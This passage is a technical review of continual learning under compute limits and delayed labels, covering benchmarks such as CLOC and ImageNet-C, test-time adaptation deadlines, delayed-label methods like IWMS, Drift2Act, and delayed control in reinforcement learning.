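Earlier benchmarks usually limited memory but not computation. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania showed in *GDumb* (2020) how well a crude method could do under those rules. GDumb fills a small memory with roughly equal numbers of examples from each class, but doesn't train a network as the stream arrives. When predictions are needed, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples alone. The paper reports that the method reached state-of-the-art accuracy in almost all the experiments, often by a large margin, although it was not designed for continual learning. A benchmark is a poor test of learning from streams if a network gains nothing from training throughout the stream.

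GDumb does especially badly when its memory holds few examples, according to *RanDumb*, which proposes another simple baseline for that case. This baseline stores no examples and processes each image once, using a fixed random transformation in place of learned features. It did significantly better than continually trained deep networks on many benchmarks.

Repeated retraining from scratch also becomes impractical when computation is limited. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) included GDumb in a test that restricted both computation and labels. The three streams had 20 steps each: ImageNet10k, with about 9,500 classes and labels for 1% of the images; CLOC, with labels for 0.5%; and the landmark photographs, with labels for 5%. Each step allowed between 500 and 1,000 updates. The table gives percentage accuracy at the end of each stream.

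| Method | ImageNet10k | CLOC | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on the whole dataset | 18.2 | 8.6 | 38.2 |
| DietCL | 16.8 | 6.0 | 24.3 |
| Replay | 14.9 | 4.6 | 22.8 |
| CaSSLe | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| GDumb | 4.6 | 3.2 | 8.8 |

On ImageNet10k, replay was most accurate with about 400 updates per step. With fewer updates, its accuracy dropped, partly because of the stability gap, in which a network loses old abilities at the start of a step and recovers them later. A new step could begin before the network had recovered. With more updates, accuracy dropped because the network overfitted the few labelled images.

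Zhang and colleagues designed DietCL to use the remaining computation better. It divides the budget equally among new labelled images, stored labelled images and new unlabelled images. It hides patches of each unlabelled image and trains the network to reconstruct them. Once the budget passes a set threshold, all further updates use stored labelled images.

Unlabelled data accounts for less than half of DietCL's improvement over replay on ImageNet10k. In a test that added DietCL's parts one at a time, the total gain was 1.85 points. Reconstructing the unlabelled images contributed 0.86 points, and restricting some of the training to the classes in the current step contributed the same amount. CaSSLe also learns from unlabelled images, but it was designed for the equivalent of about 50,000 updates per step, so its score after 500 updates is weak evidence about the method in general.

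As more labels become available, compute can become the limiting resource. Increasing the share of labelled images from 1% to 5% clearly helped DietCL, but going from 5% to 10% did not, probably because 500 updates were too few to use the additional labels. The exact label rates are uncertain for two of the streams. For CLOC, the appendix lists 1,000 labelled images out of 1.9 million per step, which is about 0.05%, not the stated 0.5%. The count for the landmark stream does not match its stated rate either.

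### High scores from runs of identical labels

Neighbouring photographs on CLOC often share a label, and Ghunaim and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations may have favoured replay.

Hammoud and colleagues found that a blind classifier could reach 17% on CLOC by always giving the most common of the last ten labels, which is about 3 points below replay and above RWalk, MIR, PoLRS and GSS. The comparison favours the blind classifier because it gets the correct label for each photograph before predicting the next, while replay had to predict 128 at a time. Even so, an online accuracy of 20% on this stream is poor evidence that a model can recognise places.

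Neural networks can exploit the same runs of labels. On the landmark stream, a network that trained all its layers on only the newest images reached 78% online accuracy, while one that trained on random draws from everything stored reached 34%. But when tested at the end on images from the whole stream, the first network scored 7% and the second scored 42%.

As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues propose near-future accuracy, which tests a network on images further ahead in the stream. They use the smallest distance at which the blind classifier drops to chance, so that the test images still resemble the latest training images. That distance is 256 images on the landmark stream and 16,384 on CLOC. On the landmark stream, networks that trained only on the newest images lost about 70 points under this measure. Networks that trained on random draws scored about the same as before and took the lead.

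Near-future accuracy also removes some useful information. If consecutive photographs tend to come from the same place, a system labeling them should use that pattern. But it can do so only if the correct label for the previous photograph has already arrived, which is unrealistic in many applications.

This criticism does not weaken the case for simple methods much. Prabhu and colleagues scored their models on separate test sets, where repeating the last label would not help, and random draws from memory still did best overall. Under near-future accuracy, the best method depended on the budget. With ten updates per batch of landmark photographs, replay with a modified output layer did best, at 38%. With only one update, the best was ACM, at 29%, which looks up similar stored images without training the network.

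### Deadlines for test-time adaptation

*Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar time limit to methods that adapt without labels. Images arrive as fast as a frozen model can process them. A method that takes k times as long adapts to one batch in every k, and the most recently adapted version of the model labels the batches in between. Per-batch normalisation keeps up with the stream, while Tent adapts to about one batch in three. DDA, which uses an image-generating model to clean up each input, adapts to one in 810.

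The table shows average error rates in percent on ImageNet-C, with a reset before each corruption. The frozen model's error was 82.0%.

| Method | Stream waits | Stream keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Per-batch normalisation | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 68.0 |

SHOT, published in 2020, makes individual predictions more confident while keeping the predicted classes varied. SAR, from 2023, adds a filter to Tent that excludes images with noisy gradients. SAR was 3.7 points better than SHOT when the data stream paused for adaptation, but 4.3 points worse in the timed test, where the stream did not pause. SHOT improved slightly when it adapted to fewer batches. Some selective methods still did well in the timed test. EATA, for example, had a lower error than SHOT on every noise and blur corruption.

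*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) argues that this protocol still penalizes slow methods too little. The protocol guarantees a prediction for every batch by assuming that a device can run a second model in parallel without using extra resources. The penalty also rises in steps. If a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds, methods that take 101 and 200 milliseconds both miss half the batches, so nearly halving the running time does not reduce the penalty.

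### When adaptation is worth the time

*Tempora* uses a single model and measures time in milliseconds. While the model is busy, a buffer holds the latest batch, and any earlier batches still waiting are lost. The score, called discrete utility, counts a lost batch as entirely wrong:

$$U = \alpha \,\bar{a}_{\text{served}}.$$

Here α is the share of batches served, and $\bar{a}_{\text{served}}$ is the average accuracy on them. A frozen model that keeps up serves every batch, so its utility is simply its accuracy $a_0$. An adapting method does better only if

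$$\bar{a}_{\text{served}} > \frac{a_0}{\alpha}.$$

To beat the frozen model, a method that serves half the batches must therefore be more than twice as accurate on those batches. If the frozen model gets 20% right, the method needs more than 40%. If the frozen model gets 60% right, the method cannot beat it, because it would need more than 120%.

Sreeram and colleagues tested nine adaptation methods on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. At the fastest setting, a batch of 64 images arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, just slow enough for the frozen model to keep up. Tent took 97.1 milliseconds per batch, so it could process about 39.9/97.1, or 41%, of the batches. The break-even column below is the frozen model's 18.2% accuracy divided by the share of batches processed.

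| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Batches served | Accuracy when served | Accuracy needed to break even | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 38.7 | 100% | 18.2% | – | 18.2% |
| Per-batch normalisation | 41.1 | 97.2% | 31.7% | 18.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 | 41.2% | 40.3% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 | 41.0% | 45.6% | 44.4% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 | 25.1% | 46.0% | 72.5% | 11.5% |
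| SAR | 195.2 | 20.6% | 37.6% | 88.3% | 7.8% |

ETA scores barely higher than the frozen model and Tent scores lower, although both are more than twice as accurate as the frozen model on the batches they serve. Per-batch normalisation easily scores highest because it adds only a millisecond or two. SAR cannot match it, because that would require an accuracy of 149.5%.

These differences shrink when methods have more time. With a batch every 159.6 milliseconds, the ranking of methods was almost the same as with no time limit (a rank correlation of 0.97). At the fastest setting, the correlation was −0.19.

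Two other scores in *Tempora* cover different kinds of time pressure. One is for interactive use, where a late answer still has some value. It multiplies accuracy by

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + d/(T-\lambda)},$$

where d is the extra delay, λ is the frozen model's normal running time, and T is the response time at which an answer loses half its value. For ETA, d is about 58 milliseconds. If T is 50 milliseconds, κ is about 0.15, and ETA's accuracy of 48.4% becomes a utility of 7.2%.

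The other score limits the total time a method can spend on adaptation, after which the model freezes. With a limit of one second, most methods that update weights by gradient descent froze after about 20 batches and then had an accuracy of 0.1%, the same as random guessing. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalisation statistics that had not yet settled. SHOT kept the statistics from the original training and stayed at 32.2%. Stopping an adaptation method early can leave a model much less accurate than if it had never adapted.

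The three scores, at different degrees of time pressure, gave 16 timed settings, or 240 comparisons across the 15 corruptions. CMF, which smooths changes to the weights over time, was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions without a time limit. It lost 211 of the 240 timed comparisons and did worse than the frozen model in 79. ETA won 103 of the timed comparisons, although it had not won on any corruption without a time limit.

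The figure of 211 depends partly on the time limits Sreeram and colleagues chose, since CMF does better when the limits are loose. They also used a single random seed, default settings and one type of graphics card for these comparisons. In further tests with other models, datasets and a small Raspberry Pi computer, the rankings again changed under tighter time limits, but different methods won. With a vision transformer, for example, NEO, which adjusts the network's features without gradient updates, won most often. The evidence is therefore stronger for testing methods at the speed of the intended application than for choosing any particular method.

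Each corruption lasted only 781 batches before a reset, which is too short to show the slow collapse that Press and colleagues found over millions of images.

### Whether a limited learner should forget

The experiments on labelled streams differ in how much weight they give to old knowledge. Kumar and colleagues judge an agent by its average reward under a limit on computation, so they value memory only as far as it raises future reward. On this view, an agent that cannot retain everything should forget whatever is least useful.

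Suppose an agent has room for only one of two rules. On questions that a rule covers, the agent is right 90% of the time if it knows the rule and 50% if it does not. An old rule will apply to 1% of future questions and a new one to 20%. Keeping the old rule adds 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 correct answers per question, while learning the new one adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The agent should learn the new rule, even though its score on a test of the old one would fall by 40 points. But if mistakes on the old rule do 30 times as much harm, keeping it is worth 30 × 0.004 = 0.12, which is more than 0.08, so the agent should keep it. The right amount of forgetting therefore depends on how often old situations return and how much harm mistakes then do, and the agent may not know either.

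Ghunaim and colleagues take a similar position on natural streams. They point out that a stream of photographs of electronic devices is less likely to contain devices from 1995 than from 2022. On CLOC, GSS used six times as much computation as plain replay. It retained only 1.5 points more accuracy on old photographs, and its online accuracy was much lower. But this comparison relies partly on online accuracy, which sequences of identical labels can inflate.

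Hammoud and colleagues offer better evidence for the other side. Methods that retained more tended to have higher near-future accuracy, which does not directly measure memory of the past. They argue that old images help a model recognise the same things under new conditions, such as the Eiffel Tower in unfamiliar weather. With ten updates per batch on the landmark stream, the method with the best near-future accuracy also scored 77% on retention.

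The relationship is not exact, though. Models trained on an equal mix of the newest images and random draws retained less than models trained only on random draws, but were about as accurate on near-future images. Some of what the models trained only on random draws retained was apparently unnecessary for the near future. It might have become useful later, but a test a few hundred or a few thousand images ahead cannot show that.

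Limited capacity also does not justify all forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its first list because of the order of training, not because it lacked capacity. Showing that forgetting was worthwhile would require comparing the learner with one that remembers more on the same budget. In such a comparison on the landmark stream, with equal computation, a learner trained only on the newest images retained far less than one trained on random draws and was also less accurate on images that arrived soon afterward.

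## Labels that arrive late

In the timed experiments on labelled streams, the correct answers were available at once, and a model fell behind only because it was slow to train. But labels can arrive late because people need time to produce them. Botos and colleagues combined three stressors: the data shift, the labels arrive d steps late, and every method has the same computational budget for its updates.

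If labels arrive 100 steps late, for example, a model at step 500 can train on the labelled batches 1 to 400. If its method can use images without labels, it can also train on the images in batches 401 to 500. The unlabelled images are therefore always newer than the labelled ones.

The baseline, plain training, ignores the unlabelled images. It uses a form of replay in which each update combines the newest labelled batch with a random batch from a memory of up to 524,288 images.

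### How much accuracy a delay costs

Two of the four streams are the Flickr photographs from 2007 to 2014 (CLOC) and the landmark photographs. The third, Functional Map of the World, has satellite images from 2002 to 2017, and the model has to identify the type of land use. The fourth, Yearbook, has 33,431 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1930 and 2013, and the model has to classify each student as male or female. The table gives the online accuracy of plain training in percent.

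| Stream | Updates per step | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 2 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Landmarks | 8 | 24.1 | 16.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| Satellite images | 16 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Yearbook | 16 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 76.5 | 63.0 |

The paper's text gives conflicting losses for the satellite images. The figures here come from its graphs and agree with the recovery scores it reports.

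On CLOC, a delay of 100 steps lowers performance by 8.6 points, and just over half of that loss comes from the first ten steps. The stream averages roughly 13,000 photographs a day and a batch holds 128, so 100 steps last about a day and ten steps a little over two hours. The places people upload photographs from can change within two hours, although the look of a region hardly can.

Botos and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses to distribution shift, and mention as a complementary explanation that images with the same label arrive in bursts. The way the losses grow with delay suggests that bursts matter a great deal. Hammoud and colleagues' blind classifier, which only copies recent labels, drops to chance when predicting 256 images ahead on the landmark stream and 16,384 images ahead on CLOC. On the landmark stream, a delay of 10 steps is 640 images, already past that distance, and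 causes 7.8 of the 9.3 points lost at 100 steps. On CLOC, even 100 steps is only 12,800 images, short of that distance, and accuracy keeps falling over the whole range. Much of the accuracy lost to delay on these two streams may therefore come from losing the shortcut of copying recent labels.

### A change in fashion, noticed years late

Yearbook has only about 260 steps, so the same delays cover a much larger part of the stream. In calendar time they are about 3, 17 and 34 years.

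A model's predictions are only guesses until its first labels arrive, which with the longest delay doesn't happen until 1972. Its accuracy then rises steeply, but this coincides with a change in men's hair. As more male students wore long hair or an afro, accuracy fell with all four delays, including zero. Botos and colleagues suspect that the models were using hairstyle to tell men from women. They cite earlier work in which networks trained to estimate when the portraits were taken had learned features related to hair.

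With immediate labels, the drop in accuracy was small and brief. A three-year delay made it deeper but hardly longer. With delays of 17 and 34 years, accuracy fell to about the same low point, but it recovered later and more slowly with the 34-year delay. Models with late labels kept associating long hair with women, as they had before, because they had not yet received any labels that contradicted this.

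The final online accuracy of 63.0% reflects both this failure and the wait for the first labels. If the most delayed model had guessed correctly half the time for 100 steps and then matched the model without delay, its average accuracy would have been about 79%. On this rough estimate, the initial wait accounts for about half of the 34 points lost.

Some of the later recovery may not have required learning. In a separate test, Botos and colleagues used plain training on about the first half of the stream of photographs. The model was then 65% accurate on the next eighth but 90% accurate on the last eighth, presumably because the fashion had passed. A model whose labels arrive late can therefore appear to catch up when the data have only become more like its old training data.

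### What more computation repaired

Botos and colleagues also varied the number of updates per step. The table shows the results, in percent, for a shorter run of the landmark stream.

| Updates per step | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 22.2 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 12.8 |

More updates raised accuracy at every delay, but most when labels arrived immediately. A 100-step delay lowered accuracy by 1.1 points with one update and by 9.4 points with 12. An experimenter who tested only one update would have concluded that delay has little effect.

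More computation can make up for late labels on this stream. With labels 100 steps late, the model needed 12 updates per step to reach 12.8%, whereas it would have needed about five with immediate labels.

On CLOC, more computation didn't help when the delay was long. With no delay, accuracy rose from 14.8% at the smallest budget to more than 25% at larger ones. With a delay of 100 steps, it stayed between 9.3% and 9.6% at every budget. Extra updates fit the model more closely to the labels it already has, but on CLOC those labels apparently contained little more that was useful for predicting the labels of current photographs.

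### Learning from images that have no labels yet

The newest images are the most similar to those the model will face next, so a method that learns from them without labels might recover some of the loss. Botos and colleagues tested three kinds of method:

- **Self-supervised learning** trains the network on a task that needs no labels, such as giving similar features to two altered copies of the same image.
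- **Pseudo-labelling** uses a slowly changing copy of the model to guess labels for the new images, then trains the model on these guesses as well as on the true labels it has.
- **Test-time adaptation** copies the model after its ordinary training, adapts the copy with one step on the newest images and uses it for the next predictions.

An update with self-supervised learning or pseudo-labelling takes twice as much compute as an ordinary one, so these methods make half as many updates. Test-time adaptation makes one fewer ordinary update per step. The table shows the online accuracy, in percent, of the best method of each kind at a delay of 100 steps.

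| Method | CLOC | Landmarks | Satellite images | Yearbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no delay | 20.3 | 24.1 | 63.0 | 97.0 |
| Plain training | 11.7 | 14.8 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| Self-supervised learning | 11.6 | 12.7 | 53.6 | 65.3 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 11.5 | 12.1 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| Test-time adaptation | 8.6 | 9.0 | 43.8 | 66.8 |

On the first three streams, plain training on late labels did better than all three methods. Test-time adaptation gained 3.8 points on Yearbook, a partial exception, but that is only 11% of the loss caused by the delay, and the evidence is limited because the stream is short and the paper reports no error bars. With a delay of ten steps, every method there was within 0.2 points of plain training.

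Botos and colleagues blame the amount of computation that self-supervised learning requires. They also tested it on the first tenth of CLOC with a delay of ten steps. With five updates each, a self-supervised method called BYOL reached 9.6% and plain training reached 7.5%. They conclude that the unlabelled images help, but that using the same computation for more plain updates helps more.

The paper's results do not support this conclusion for that part of the stream. Plain training reached only 7.4% with ten updates, which take as much compute as five with BYOL. In another comparison on CLOC at equal compute, one self-supervised method beat plain training by 0.6 points at delays of both 50 and 100 steps. The paper's claim that none of the 12 methods beat plain training is therefore too strong. However, the first tenth of CLOC was also used to tune the methods' settings, which may have favoured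 BYOL. The case against self-supervised learning is much clearer on the landmark stream, where the best such method scored 9.3% at a delay of ten steps, compared with 13.4% for plain training.

Botos and colleagues suggest that test-time adaptation did poorly because the stream violates the methods' assumptions. Test-time adaptation is designed for a model that has finished training and faces stable conditions with plenty of unlabelled images. Here the model was still learning, and there were very few images from the newest conditions. The slow collapse seen over millions of images is not the cause of the poor results, because each adapted copy lasts for only one step and errors cannot accumulate from one copy to the next. Losing one ordinary update per step does not fully explain them either, because on the satellite images the method still made 15 of the 16 updates and ended up 11.8 points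 behind.

### Choosing old examples that resemble the new images

Botos and colleagues propose a method that uses the unlabelled images only to decide which labelled images to train on. They call it importance-weighted memory sampling (IWMS), and it has five steps:

1. The model predicts a label for each new image.
2. The program finds stored images whose true label matches the prediction.
3. It measures how similar each of these is to the new image, by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. It saves the features of each image when the model first processes it, so they need no recalculation.
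4. It draws stored images at random, with higher probabilities for more similar ones.
5. The model trains on the chosen images in place of the newest labelled batch.

If a new photograph shows the Eiffel Tower at night, the model would ideally train on older night-time photographs of the tower. A wrong prediction leads to an unhelpful choice of older photograph, but that photograph still has its true label. With pseudo-labelling, the model would train on the wrong label itself.

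Both the predicted label and the similarity matter. On the landmark stream, the full method reached 23.5% accuracy, compared with 15.7% when the program chose by similarity alone.

To measure how much of the damage a method repairs, Botos and colleagues divide its gain over plain training by the loss that the delay caused:

$$R_d = \frac{A_d^{\text{method}} - A_d^{\text{plain}}}{A_0^{\text{plain}} - A_d^{\text{plain}}}.$$

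On CLOC with a delay of 100 steps, IWMS reached 13.1%. Its recovery score is (13.1 − 11.7) / (20.3 − 11.7) = 1.4 / 8.6, or 16%. The table gives the scores for every stream, calculated the same way.

| Stream | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| Landmarks | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Satellite images | 140% | 67% | 45% |
| Yearbook | 2% | 3% | 5% |

A score can exceed 100% because the formula compares two different training methods. IWMS with late labels can beat plain training with immediate labels because it chooses better training images. The paper gives no results for IWMS without delay, so the scores don't measure how much accuracy IWMS itself loses when labels are late.

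Another experiment suggests that much of the gain depends little on the new images. On the landmark stream with a delay of 100 steps, plain training scored 13.1% in this comparison. Replacing the newest labelled batch with a second random batch from memory raised accuracy to 17.3%, and using images chosen by IWMS instead raised it to 22.2%. Nearly half the improvement therefore came from no longer concentrating on the newest labels. This agrees with Prabhu and colleagues' finding that random draws from memory are a strong baseline.

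When the delay grew from 10 to 100 steps, IWMS lost about as much accuracy as plain training. IWMS lost 4.2 points on CLOC and 5.1 on the satellite images, compared with 4.1 and 4.9 for plain training. IWMS is clearly the better method on three of the four streams, but there is little evidence that it makes a model less sensitive to longer delays.

The method depends on having useful old examples. Landmarks look much the same from year to year, and the memory was large enough to hold the entire landmark stream. At a delay of 100 steps, accuracy was 16.2% with 10,000 stored images and 19.7% with 80,000. On CLOC, many photographs, such as close-ups of flowers, contain no clue to their location, so a similar old photograph may come from anywhere.

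Another difficulty with Yearbook is that if the model misclassifies a man with long hair as a woman, IWMS searches for similar portraits among the women, which would tend to reinforce the mistake. The same problem should arise under concept drift generally, because stored labels follow the old rule.

IWMS needs no extra backward passes, but it can take longer to run than plain training. Training took 61 hours instead of 52 on CLOC, and 3.5 hours instead of 2.3 on the satellite images.

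### What theory predicts

Mathematical work on online learning usually measures the effect of delay by regret, here meaning how many more mistakes a learner makes than the best fixed rule. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret when the data come from a fixed random source, but multiplies it when an adversary chooses the data.

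When the data source is fixed, late labels are as informative as prompt ones. At step t, a learner with delay d has the labels that a learner without delay had at step t − d. It makes the same progress d steps later, so it should make at most about d extra mistakes over the whole stream.

An adversary can change the data while the learner is waiting. One way to cope is to run d + 1 copies of a learner in rotation. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, its previous label has arrived, so each copy learns as if there were no delay. But each copy sees only T/(d + 1) of the T items. If a learner without delay has a regret of √n after n items, the copies together have a regret of

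$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}} = \sqrt{(d+1)\,T}.$$

Suppose T is 10,000 and d is 99. Without delay, the regret is 100. With delay, it is at most about 199 for a fixed source but 1,000 for the rotating copies.

In both cases, regret per step still shrinks towards zero, but the best fixed rule may itself be poor when conditions keep changing. If the correct rule changes abruptly every 1,000 steps and labels arrive 100 steps late, the learner must answer the first 100 steps after each change without any labels from the new rule. Those steps make up about 10% of the stream, however long it runs.

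The simplest approach in online learning is to update on each label when it arrives and store nothing. This also failed on large image streams. Botos and colleagues found that, with a delay of ten steps, its accuracy was only about 0.5% on the landmark stream. On CLOC, it reached 6.3% after 105,000 steps.

Data-stream researchers use the term "verification latency" for the delay before a label arrives. Some study extreme cases in which labels never arrive. According to Botos and colleagues, experiments in this literature mostly use spam detection or simple artificial data. Most of this work also treats older and newer unlabelled items alike. If annotators label only some items from each period, a method can use those to interpret the rest, but when all recent items are unlabelled, it has to extrapolate from older conditions.

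### Choosing a response before the labels arrive

A team whose labels are late must also decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift2Act, a program that chooses among several responses, each with a penalty in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost | Waiting period before it can be repeated |
|---|---|---|
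| Do nothing | 0 | – |
| Recalibrate the model's confidence | 0.2 | – |
| Adapt to the recent unlabelled inputs | 1.0 | – |
| Request labels | 0.05 per label | – |
| Abstain and hand cases to people | 0.3 | – |
| Roll back to an earlier version | 1.5 | 400 steps |
| Retrain | 12.0 | 800 steps |

The program can request at most 3,000 labels over the whole stream, and each arrives 50 steps after the request. The program compares recent inputs with a reference set and estimates the probabilities of four situations: no drift, covariate shift, concept drift, and drift that affects only a subgroup. A precomputed table gives the expected benefit of each response in each situation. Adaptation, for instance, has an expected benefit of 0.70 under covariate shift but only 0.30 under concept drift.

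The program then checks a small random sample of labels to see whether the model is still safe to use. If $\hat R_t$ is the share of errors among n labels at step t, the upper bound on the model's error rate is

$$U_t = \hat R_t + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\!\left(\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\,\delta_t}\right)}, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

The square root is a safety margin, which shrinks as n grows. Checking a bound repeatedly gives it more chances to be wrong, so the formula divides a total failure probability δ, here 5%, among all steps and sample sizes. The bound therefore stays valid even if the program decides how many labels to request as it goes. If the bound is at most 20%, the program chooses one of the responses that use few resources. Otherwise it abstains and schedules a rollback, or retraining if it is too soon for another rollback.

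The guarantee requires uniform random sampling from a window of recent inputs, independently of the labels not yet seen. This assumption can easily fail in practice. If doctors confirm complications sooner than recoveries, the labels that arrive first are not from a random sample of patients. Requesting labels for the hardest cases, which may be the most useful for training, would also violate the assumption.

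The guarantee also covers only the average error over a window of 1,024 steps, which in the published algorithm ends 50 steps before the present so that labels are available. Suppose the model's error rate jumps from 10% to 50%. The window's average error reaches 20% only once the window includes 256 steps from after the jump, which takes about 306 steps. Until then, a correct bound on that average could permit a model that is wrong half the time. The program would have to rely on its unlabelled signals to notice the change sooner.

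Lamaakal and colleagues tested the program on three streams. The table shows their results on tissue images from several hospitals. A violation is a step at which the error rate on the cases the model answers exceeds 20%. Recovery time is the number of steps from the start of the drift until that rate is back at 20% or lower.

| Method | Total cost | Violations | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
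| Raise an alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Abstain when uncertain | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The paper's results contradict each other under its own definitions. It reports that the bound prevents all violations while using less than half the resources of constant adaptation. But it also reports that the error rate takes 62 steps to return to 20%, which means there must have been at least 62 violations. The other rows have the same problem.

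The bound also seems too strict for the label budget. The program requests at most 64 labels at a time. Even with all 64, the safety margin is 0.31 at the first step and 0.45 at step 1,000, so the bound would exceed 20% even if the model made no errors in the sample. By the printed formula, the program would always abstain, yet Lamaakal and colleagues report that it intervened unnecessarily in only about 10% of steps. Approving the model at step 1,000 would take about 370 labels, roughly an eighth of the budget for the entire stream, even if the model made no errors on them.

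## Control with delayed sensors, actions and rewards

A robot that reacts late keeps moving in the meantime, so the delay changes the situation it has to deal with next. A late label leaves an image classifier out of date but doesn't change the next image. Researchers mostly study delayed control with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action according to a rule called its policy, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. The standard theory assumes that observations are current and actions take effect at once.

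*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine difficulties of real systems that most research simulations leave out. Four are delays, limited data, changing or partly hidden conditions, and a deadline for computing each action. The others are learning from fixed logs, large numbers of sensors and actions, safety constraints, conflicting goals, and operators' need for explanations. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduces the real-world reinforcement learning suite, a set of simulated robot tasks with adjustable settings for every difficulty except the need for explanations.

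### How the suite delays a robot

The main experiments use four tasks. In one, the agent swings a pole upright on a moving cart. In the other three, it makes a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a humanoid walk. The cart needs one control signal and the humanoid needs 21.

A buffer between the agent and the robot creates the delays. With an action delay of n steps, the robot carries out each action n steps after the agent chooses it. With an observation delay of n steps, the agent sees the state from n steps ago. With a reward delay, only the reward arrives late.

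Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes at each setting, with five random seeds. The score was the average total reward over the last 100 episodes. The agents therefore had plenty of time to adapt to a delay, so any remaining loss was not just due to the delay being new to them.

Observation and action delays ranged from 0 to 20 steps. Scores fell quickly as either delay increased, and by similar amounts. Reward delays went up to 100 steps. On three of the tasks, scores dropped significantly only when rewards were delayed by about 100 steps, but on the humanoid task they fell quickly as the reward delay increased.

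An agent can also be slow because its computer cannot process every observation. The suite simulates this by making the robot repeat each action for several steps. More repeats generally lowered scores, but the four-legged robot coped better than the cart or the two-legged walker, even though it has more sensors and controls than either. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its stability, since a robot that stays upright by itself can wait longer for a new instruction.

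### Why the agent has to remember its own actions

Suppose a robot arm is 1 cm past its target, and at every step a controller moves it back by the last error it received. The table shows the position error in centimetres when each reading reaches the controller after a delay of zero, one or two steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
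| Delay of 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Delay of 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With a delay of one step, the arm swings back and forth forever, and with a delay of two steps, the swings grow. The controller's first correction is right, but the controller repeats it because its measurements don't yet show the result. Alves Neto (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* that even small delays can destabilise a stable system.

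A controller that remembers its own moves avoids the problem. At step 1 it still sees an error of 1 cm, but it knows that it has since moved the arm back by 1 cm, so it stays still. The usual solution in reinforcement learning works the same way. The agent receives an enlarged state, made up of the last state it has seen and every action it has chosen since. With a delay of 3 steps, for example, the agent at step 10 has last seen the state from step 7, so its enlarged state is

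$$(s_7,\; a_7,\; a_8,\; a_9).$$

A delay of Δ steps adds Δ past actions in the same way.

The enlarged state contains everything the agent can know about the present, so ordinary algorithms work on it again. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* that the best policy for the enlarged problem is also the best policy for the original problem with delay.

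The drawback is that the state space grows exponentially with the delay. With 4 possible actions and a delay of 5 steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of recent actions, so the state space grows 1,024-fold. With a delay of 10 steps, it grows more than a million-fold. An agent that learned about each case separately would need correspondingly more experience. Neural networks can generalise between similar cases, but their input still grows. The simulated ant robot in Lee and colleagues' tests has 27 sensor readings and 8 control signals, so with a delay of 20 steps the network receives 27 + 20 × 8 = 187 numbers.

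Even the best policy cannot fully compensate for delay, because the agent cannot know about random disturbances since its last observation. Without such disturbances, it could in principle calculate the present state exactly. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, point out that delay should make no difference in theory to robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, whose motion is deterministic, so they added 5% noise to the actions in their tests. The 2020 suite also uses MuJoCo, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe their learners as naive and not designed for these difficulties. Much of the harm from delay in their results was therefore avoidable in principle.

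### Why late rewards usually do less harm

An agent with a reward delay still sees the present state and can act on it immediately. The delay affects only what it learns from. Let $r_t$ be the reward that belongs to step t, and let γ, slightly below 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step it has to wait. If rewards arrive n steps late, the total that the agent receives from step t onwards is

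$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k-n} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k-n} + \gamma^n\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j r_{t+j}.$$

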